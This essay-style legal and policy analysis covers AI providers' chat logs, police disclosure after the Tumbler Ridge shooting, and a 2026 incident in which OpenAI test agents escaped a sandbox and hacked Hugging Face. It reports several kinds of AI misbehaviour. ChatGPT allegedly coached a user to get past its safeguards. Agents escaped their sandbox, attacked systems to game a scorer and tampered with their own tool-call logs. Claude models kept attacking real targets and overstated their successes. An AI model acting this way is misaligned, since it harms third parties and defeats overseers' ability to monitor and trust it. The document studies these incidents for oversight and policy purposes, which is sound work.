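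The railroad tests were still constitutional because the Court found that safety justified them without individual suspicion. A legislature could make a similar case for AI monitoring, particularly if the monitoring aimed to prevent attacks and the company used the results to block dangerous requests. The case would be weaker if the company sent the results to prosecutors. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a public hospital's program of testing pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and giving positive results to the police.

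A badly designed mandate could therefore make prosecutions harder, because a defendant who could not challenge Anthropic's voluntary scan might get the results of a compulsory one excluded. A requirement to keep logs is less likely to have this effect, since a company can store logs without searching them, although the police might still need a warrant to get them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, is less coercive than a statute because it is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. It was signed in September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Neither step requires a company to search a particular user's chats. Anthropic and OpenAI were also monitoring for misuse long before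 the accord and have commercial reasons to continue, so a defendant would struggle to prove that the government was behind a search.

Under *Skinner*, a search can count as government action even if the program behind it is called voluntary. The defendant's argument would be much stronger if officials told companies which subjects to scan for, required auditors to check that they did, and expected to receive the names of flagged users. A standard would carry less risk if it required a company to have an effective system for preventing misuse but let the company choose the method and decide what to report.

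An investigation can also begin with private searches and later include government ones. Anthropic says it detected the espionage campaign itself, which makes its first searches private. It then coordinated with the authorities while it continued investigating. If an official had asked it to search a particular account for more evidence, a court could have treated that search as the government's, even if the same employee had searched another account on her own initiative an hour earlier. Providers can protect themselves and later prosecutions by recording who requested each search and why.

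### The same inquiry with fewer records

If Anthropic had deleted each request as soon as it answered it, the inquiry would probably have failed at the start. The individual tasks looked legitimate, and the company noticed the campaign because the activity continued. With a day of logs, it might still have noticed the high rate of requests, but it would have struggled to identify organizations the group had targeted earlier in the week. Keeping logs for 30 days would have covered the whole ten-day inquiry and, in the later case of the stolen API key, all three weeks of misuse. Keeping them for seven days would have lost the first two weeks of that misuse.

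If instead Anthropic had kept the logs but no employee could read them, its software could still have flagged and banned the accounts. The company would have had more trouble confirming the break-ins and deciding whom to warn, because Claude had exaggerated its successes and the operators were posing as security testers. Some of this work can be automated, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data. But an automated system that bans everyone who appears to be attacking a network would also ban the real testers whom companies hire to do this.

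Customers could also review the flags themselves, an option that Anthropic and OpenAI are now developing for businesses. This would work well for a bank whose employee misuses Claude or whose API key has been stolen, but it would not have helped in September 2025 if the customer was the one spying.

Without account linking, Anthropic could have banned the first account it found while the others continued. It would also have underestimated the campaign, because the sessions in one account might have shown only a few of the 30 targets. Account linking is the step providers could most often preserve while protecting the contents of chats, since registration emails, payment details and IP addresses can connect accounts without anyone reading a prompt. But VPNs and stolen keys make those records less reliable. Anthropic compared the methods and objectives of several apparently separate criminals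 and concluded that they belonged to the same extortion operation, which it could hardly have done without the contents of their sessions.

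## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and disclosure to police

In June 2025, OpenAI considered telling Canadian police about a ChatGPT user and decided against it. On February 10, 2026, that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI held her chats and could have gone to the police without waiting for a legal demand. The case has become the main example in arguments over when an AI company should report a user, and whether the law should require it to.

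### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

Over several days that month, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had considered both banning the account and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

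OpenAI has described this threshold in different ways. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes an earlier company statement that refers to a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others." Under that wording, a credible plan would be enough even with no date set, but under O'Leary's it could fall short if the attack was months away.

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to act, and management decided not to alert the police. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit against the company that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, overruled it. No court has yet tested that claim.

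After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

Mark Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (*Mother Jones*, 2026) alleges that ChatGPT explained to the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent questions as fiction. It quotes the chatbot as telling her, "You can still be twisted," and advising her to "be clever about it." The article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If the account is accurate, OpenAI's failure began with ChatGPT's answers, before anyone had to decide whether to tell the police. Presenting the questions as fiction would also have made it harder for a reviewer to tell a real plan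 from a story.

### What OpenAI did after the shooting

OpenAI met British Columbia officials on February 11, the day after the attack. The officials say the company did not mention the banned account and did not ask for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until the next day, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the RCMP confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. The public learned about the ban later that month, when OpenAI acknowledged that it had considered referring the account to police, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

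In her letter of February 26, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria "several months ago," with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

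OpenAI may have missed an opportunity to recheck old cases. It apparently changed its criteria between the ban and the shooting, but O'Leary did not mention any effort to apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Rechecking those accounts would have been much easier than finding new cases, because reviewers had already selected them. Being able to recheck old cases would also be one of the better reasons to keep flagged chats for longer than a month.

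Altman apologized to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026). Victims' families began suing OpenAI that month and filed thirty more lawsuits in September. The province then sued in federal court in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

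The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. The company was challenging that order in late October, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### Emergency disclosure in the United States and Canada

The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose voluntarily, but section 2702(b)(8) makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may disclose communications related to an emergency if it believes in good faith that the emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury to any person and requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers non-content records.

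The provider doesn't need a judge's approval or probable cause, and its belief can be wrong as long as it was honest. But the exception permits disclosure without requiring it, so OpenAI does not violate the Act if it sees an emergency and withholds the information, even when the police ask for it.

The exception requires an emergency, but the user does not have to name a victim or a date. A vague risk of violence at some future time may not qualify. If a company lowered its threshold for disclosure far enough, it could lose its legal basis for handing over chats.

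The emergency exception does not clearly cover disclosure to the RCMP, because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States. OpenAI could still give the RCMP a user's name and IP address, because the Act restricts voluntary disclosure of such records only when the recipient is an American government body. For the chats, OpenAI would be safer going through the FBI or relying on the user's consent to its terms. O'Leary promised direct contact with Canadian police but did not explain which legal basis OpenAI would use.

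Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, also permitted a report without requiring one. It lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then inform the user in writing without delay, which could alert someone planning an attack. Another provision lets a company disclose information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

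### Two existing duties to act

Section 2258A already requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. They can face large fines if they knowingly fail to. A report from OpenAI may include the material itself and information about the user and the victim.

This duty is relatively easy to apply because the image itself is illegal, so a reviewer only has to recognize what it shows. Descriptions of a shooting are usually legal, and most people who write them will never shoot anyone, so deciding whether to report one requires predicting what the user will do.

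A closer comparison is the duty that California's highest court imposed on therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

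| Rule | What triggers it | Is disclosure required? | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | A good-faith belief that there is a danger of death or serious injury | No | An American government body |
| Canadian emergency exception | An emergency threatening life, health or security | No | Anyone who needs the information |
| Section 2258A | Knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | Yes | The national center |
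| California's rule for therapists today | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim | Yes, in effect | The victim and the police |

Courts could extend the *Tarasoff* duty to chatbot companies. People confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, and OpenAI employs people to decide whether users are dangerous. But a therapist knows the patient and is professionally trained to judge the risk, whereas a reviewer sees text from a stranger that may be fiction.

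Another obstacle is the need for an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood, and he then killed one. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn parents before releasing him. Someone who describes a school shooting without naming the school has not identified a victim either.

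### The case for reporting more

Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report. A common rule would stop each company from privately setting its own standard while also having to consider publicity and the risk of losing users. Sharma has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

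A report is also useful because the police may know things the company does not. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns, most recently in the spring of 2025. They had also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this, and the police did not know that she had spent several days describing shootings to a chatbot. Together, these facts were much more alarming than either set, which might have looked manageable alone.

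A relative told the *Globe and Mail* that the police returned the guns about a month before the attack. If OpenAI had reported the shooter in June 2025, the police would have had another reason to refuse to return them. It is less clear that refusing would have prevented the shooting, because the RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main gun used at the school. However, a court filing reported in November alleges that the RCMP had returned a gun later used in the attack.

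The most specific evidence of planning also came later, on another service. US prosecutors have charged a Washington State man, James Cody Bryant, with conspiracy, alleging that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations on Discord from November 2025 until the day of the attack. OpenAI could not have seen those messages. Van Rootselaar's June chats may not have contained an imminent plan, since she attacked eight months later. That supports OpenAI's reading of its rule, but also suggests that "imminent" was the wrong test for someone who still had time to get help or lose access to guns.

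### False reports and people in crisis

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It received 28 emergency requests from governments in the whole first half of the year, so the company may initiate most of its emergency contact with the police.

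*OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company has published no breakdown of the referrals. Outsiders cannot tell how many stopped an attack, led to treatment or sent police to the home of someone writing horror fiction. Some reports are justified, such as the one about the Florida man who told ChatGPT that he planned to murder his ex-girlfriend, but one case is little evidence about the other 200. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be much more useful if it included outcomes as well as totals.

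The threshold for reporting users to the police is hard to set. Suppose that 10,000 users a year describe shootings in detail over several days, and five of them will attack someone. If the company reports all 10,000, the police hear about every attacker, but also about 9,995 people who won't attack anyone, and they could do little more than briefly visit each person. If it reports only the 200 who mention a target or a weapon they own, the police could investigate each one properly, but the reports might miss two of the attackers.

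Those visits can do harm because a person in crisis may react badly to armed officers. In 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore during a wellness check. Innocent users could also end up in police records because of a story or a joke. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. Nora's question about her sister's painkiller could look like a threat to someone who read only that message.

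### Whether users would stop confiding

If people expect ChatGPT to report them, those who most need help may stop telling it about violent or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI would then have fewer warnings, and ChatGPT would have fewer chances to direct these people to a crisis line. A determined attacker could switch to a model that runs on a home computer, where no reviewer would see the conversations.

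The evidence for this effect comes mainly from other settings. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by about a fifth after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. His study shows that people avoid even legal reading when they think the government is watching. But looking up an article is different from confiding in a chatbot, and those readers feared mass surveillance rather than a company that reports a small number of users.

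The economist Griffin Edwards studied laws closer to the current proposals. In 2014, he compared American states that adopted therapists' duties to warn at different times and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5 percent. He suggested that patients might avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts, and that therapists might avoid dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so the exact figure is uncertain, but his result is a serious reason to doubt that a duty to report will necessarily save lives.

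Chatbot users might react less strongly. OpenAI said in 2025 that its reviewers could report imminent threats to the police, as Gizmodo described, and people kept confiding in ChatGPT. But many may not have noticed the policy, and a widely publicized law would be harder to miss. Overall use could keep growing while the small number of people with violent thoughts became more careful.

In October, OpenAI also announced tighter limits on information about past mass attacks and said that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that fixate on violence. Ending a conversation may keep the chatbot from encouraging someone, but it also stops OpenAI from seeing what that person is thinking, much as the ban did in 2025.

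### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would regulate chatbots and social media but would not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. The government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists "emergency measures in crisis situations" among the duties of chatbot companies. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously harm someone, section 51 would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation and refer the user to an appropriate crisis service.

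Companies would also have to describe any procedure they had for alerting the police and disclose how often they used it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offenses.

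Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill, argues in an *Epoch Times* article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, that these penalties would push companies to report people unnecessarily. He also points out that a chatbot would have to check every conversation to identify those covered by section 51, and that the bill does not define a crisis service, which could include the police. His first concern is partly speculative, because the bill would penalize a company for failing to disclose its reporting procedure rather than for reporting too little. But a company that wanted to impress its regulator might well set a low threshold for reporting.

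The law professor Michael Geist criticizes the decision to leave dozens of important issues to future regulations in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). The Department of Justice's legal analysis, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill could affect. As of December 5, 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

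Requiring companies to publish their thresholds and referral numbers is a sensible first step. Parliament would have little basis for choosing a mandatory threshold without knowing what happened after the referrals companies already make.

### What a warrant rule would have changed

A warrant requirement for chats would have made almost no difference in June 2025, because the police did not ask OpenAI for anything. Canada already had a stronger rule than the one American chat users want. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police generally need a judge's authorization even to get the name behind an IP address from an internet provider. That rule did not stop OpenAI from reading Van Rootselaar's chats, and it would not have stopped OpenAI from contacting the RCMP.

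The rule could have mattered if OpenAI had sent the RCMP a few alarming messages and officers had then wanted the entire account. They would normally have needed a judge's authorization, and descriptions of imaginary shootings might not have been enough evidence of a crime to get it. In an emergency, they could have acted without authorization.

Canadian law may also limit what police can do with material a company volunteers. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school board found nude images of a student on a teacher's work laptop and gave the laptop and copies of its files to the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the police still needed a warrant, because the employer could not give up the teacher's privacy rights for him. American police have more freedom to repeat a search that a private company has already made.

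This suggests that the company could report danger by sending the police only the user's identity, the messages that caused concern and a short explanation. Officers would need a warrant for the remaining chats or the agent's memory unless the danger was immediate. A law that banned voluntary disclosure would protect privacy more, but it would have prevented OpenAI from reporting the Florida man.

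### What a service without logs could have known

Even if ChatGPT had stored nothing after each answer, an automated check could have examined Van Rootselaar's messages as they arrived and blocked a reply or shown her a crisis line. The interruption that section 51 would require does not depend on a log.

The service would have struggled to recognize a pattern over several days. It could have counted flags, and the count might have justified a ban, but it would not have shown whether she was planning an attack or writing a crime story. Once the chats were gone, a dozen employees could not have debated what they meant. A reviewer alerted immediately might have seen only one exchange.

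A service without logs could still have looked for her second account by comparing email addresses, payment details or devices. But after the shooting, it would have had no chats to give the RCMP. Investigators might have found copies on her devices, but the families would have found it much harder to prove what ChatGPT told her.

It would also have been harder to blame the company for ignoring a warning. A duty to report that applies only to what a provider knows would give the provider a reason to keep fewer records or have fewer people read them. Section 2258A has the same weakness. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring AI companies to monitor for violence, but American courts might then treat the monitoring as a government search.

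## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the records investigators needed

In July 2026, OpenAI needed its records to work out what its own AI agents had done, whereas its records in the Tumbler Ridge case concerned what a user might do. Hundreds of agents the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five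 customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### How the two companies' records matched

OpenAI had evidence of trouble weeks earlier. On June 27, a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, another alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down, preserved its storage and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand how significant the message board was. More logging would not have solved that problem, because people had already seen the evidence and underestimated it.

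Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI disclosed it on July 21.

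Hugging Face's records were valuable partly because OpenAI's agents had not produced or stored them. An investigator who has only the records of the system that caused the harm cannot check them independently.

### What METR could establish

OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. Two employees of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the records they received.

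| Record | What METR learned from it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files | How the agents shared ideas and assigned one another work | Messages the agents exchanged elsewhere |
| About 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions | Which agents joined the attack, and when | Exact times for each action, and short stretches of most agents' activity |
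| The agents' written reasoning, included in the transcripts | Why they appeared to join | Any reasons the models did not write down |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How OpenAI had assembled the data | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |

From these records, METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

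The choice of transcripts mattered as much as the number. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show what proportion of agents took part, because it leaves out many that didn't. On the third visit, OpenAI added transcripts from nearly every agent that had used the board, and METR substantially revised its report.

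The agents' written reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had indicated that the intruders wanted the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended, and they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that some agents had other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining credentials.

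A log of actions alone would have been consistent with either explanation, since an agent looking for answers and an agent studying the scorer might open the same files. Which explanation is right affects how to prevent another incident. If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have focused on protecting the answer key, but if METR's explanation is right, it should probably also stop giving agents impossible tasks.

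### What METR could not determine

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, agents had tampered with the record of their own tool calls. All the cases METR found were small experiments that were easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer, not the staff. But METR could not rule out successful tampering, which might leave no trace in a transcript. Providers therefore need to store logs where agents cannot change them, as well as keep them for long enough.

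The investigators also had far too much material to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had been responsible for about 5 percent of the activity under investigation. The model made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but was not confident of being able to spot a lie.

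Other questions were outside METR's agreement with OpenAI. It looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, although agents had used similar message boards since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until July 19. METR did not assess whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. It also could not run experiments on the model behind about 95 percent of the activity, because OpenAI had locked that model away.

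### How Anthropic found its own incidents

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find out whether anything similar had happened, and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

That review was incomplete because its automated search had missed a set of transcripts, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Staff found the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

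The January incident is a good argument for keeping test logs for a long time. If Anthropic had deleted the logs after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone months before anyone knew to look for it, and the affected organization might never have heard about the break-in from Anthropic.

Complete transcripts also allowed Anthropic to correct its explanation. In July, it had said that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. To test this, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed some of the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, usually continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased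 way that justified continuing, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

METR will also investigate Anthropic's incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the incident period, so METR should be able to answer some questions it could not ask at OpenAI.

### The same inquiry in a customer's inbox

Both companies could search these transcripts freely because the agents were their own, the tasks were invented, and no customer had written the prompts. The transcripts probably contained some outsiders' data, since OpenAI's agents had read parts of private datasets, but OpenAI mainly protected its own secrets. It redacted technical details and limited METR to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

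Suppose instead each of the 1,200 agents had been working in a different customer's inbox, and Nora's agent had been among the 700 that joined the attack. Investigators would want the same kinds of records, but almost all of them would contain private material.

| Log | Private content | Who could agree to share it | What redaction could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nora's health and travel plans | Nora, or perhaps her employer on a work account | What she had authorized the agent to do |
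| Emails the agent read | Her sister's diagnosis | Nora; in practice, nobody would ask her sister | Hidden instructions in a message |
| The agent's reasoning | Conclusions drawn from the emails | Nora, though OpenAI might also call it a trade secret | The apparent motive |
| Tool calls | Search terms, recipients and bookings | Nora | Where the agent sent data |
| Memory, including old versions | Facts from earlier sessions | Nora, if she knows the entries exist | Why the agent behaved differently from others |
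| Times and account numbers | Her routine and contacts | Nora; OpenAI could already use them for security | The links between agents, unless each account keeps a consistent code |

OpenAI's own staff could open these sessions under its existing terms. Sharing them with METR would be harder. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose a message if the sender or recipient consents, so Nora could probably agree to share her sister's email. The Act also has an exception for protecting the provider's service, and OpenAI could argue that it needed outside experts to do that. Neither exception would require anyone to tell the sister.

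Relying on customers' consent would leave large gaps in the records. METR reconstructed events by tracing messages between the agents that wrote and read them. If 60 percent of customers agreed to share their sessions, and their decisions were independent, investigators would have both sides of only 36 percent of the exchanges. The missing sessions might also be the most important, because a customer whose agent had caused serious damage would have reason to refuse.

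The incident would also be harder to find. Anthropic could start by looking for web addresses because its test agents were not supposed to be online. Nora's agent is supposed to visit a travel site, so the same search would flag almost every customer. The provider would need a more specific clue, such as an address the victim had reported, or would have to let software examine the contents of everyone's sessions.

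Redaction would rule out some of the most useful experiments. Anthropic was able to change one piece of evidence in a transcript without changing the rest. If OpenAI had blanked out the sister's email, investigators could not have been sure that the agent would react to the remaining text as it had to the original. They could have replaced the email with an invented one of similar length and tone, but they would have had to guess which details had influenced the agent. Anthropic also published the entire Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, but it could not reasonably publish a customer's inbox.

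Supervised access would preserve more of the evidence. Investigators could read complete sessions on the provider's premises, take no copies and publish only conclusions. METR's visits to OpenAI worked roughly this way, but OpenAI decided which data to provide and could remove nonpublic information from the published report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some drafting decisions. If the records included customers' data, a company would have another reason to withhold evidence, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was doing so to protect its users or itself.

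A sensible procedure would be for the provider to immediately preserve the sessions linked to an incident, check their times, account codes and destinations first, and let a small team read in full only the sessions that those records suggested were relevant. This would affect far fewer people than the order to keep nearly all deleted ChatGPT conversations. It would work only if the provider noticed the incident before the sessions were deleted on the normal schedule. OpenAI identified the July attack within two weeks of the agents' first unauthorized internet access that month, but a customer's chats from the earlier episodes in May could already have been deleted by then.

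### What companies must report

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates a similar duty. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House added a federal demand in October 2026. An Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form during testing. The White House task force called notification a national security obligation but specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

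| Rule | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 | Requires session logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | No |
| White House mandate | Immediately | Announced in October 2026 | No such requirement announced |

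Whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face attack is debatable. The law's definition of a reportable incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym was designed to produce hacking, not deception, which favors reporting. But METR found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, which weighs against it.

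Even if SB 53 had applied, California would have learned little about the cause from the first report. The law requires only the date, a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on August 4 in California and July 23 in New York. METR did not receive its full set of transcripts until mid-August, after both deadlines.

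Neither state law requires a company to keep the logs that would let someone check this description. SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted text for five years, but those documents do not record what an agent did. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law closer to California's. European law includes some duties to keep logs.

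METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder. Legally requiring companies to preserve logs after they discover an incident would be a modest step toward this. The requirement could apply first to test agents, where it would have almost no effect on customers' privacy.

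### What regulators have demanded

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went beyond these reports and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. He sued the company on November 16. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. It seeks changes to the company's practices, financial penalties and any profits from the alleged violations.

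The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. If those figures are right and count the same kind of incident, investigators learned of roughly three times as many incidents as OpenAI had made public. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

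In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The article does not mention customers' chats. Later that month, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

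Regulators can get test transcripts fairly easily, because no customer has a privacy claim in them. OpenAI says experts such as the security firm CrowdStrike were helping its lawyers, so it might claim privilege over some of their analysis. Privilege would not cover the underlying logs, since a company can't make an existing record confidential by giving it to a lawyer.

Customers' chats have little bearing on an attack by test agents, but OpenAI's defense could make them relevant. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack. If it made that argument in court, California could ask for records from those products to test the claim. OpenAI's fair-use defense similarly made customers' chats relevant in the copyright litigation.

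The risk is greater in another case. In October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. ChatGPT's responses to those users would be central evidence.

The Stored Communications Act would restrict such demands if it covers ChatGPT. In *FTC v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2000), a federal court in California refused to let the FTC identify Netscape's account holders with a subpoena issued to gather evidence in a lawsuit, because the Act did not list that kind of subpoena. The Act does list administrative subpoenas, which the FTC can issue during an investigation, so the agency could probably use one to get names and IP addresses, and perhaps some chats if it notified the customer.

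Under *Warshak* and *Chatrie*, users have a strong argument that the government needs a warrant to get their chats anyway. The FTC conducts civil investigations and cannot apply for a search warrant, so if one were required, it would generally have to rely on users who chose to share their chats. It could also ask OpenAI for statistics, or for de-identified conversations like those the newspapers received. OpenAI could object that the Fourth Amendment restricts the FTC but not the newspapers.

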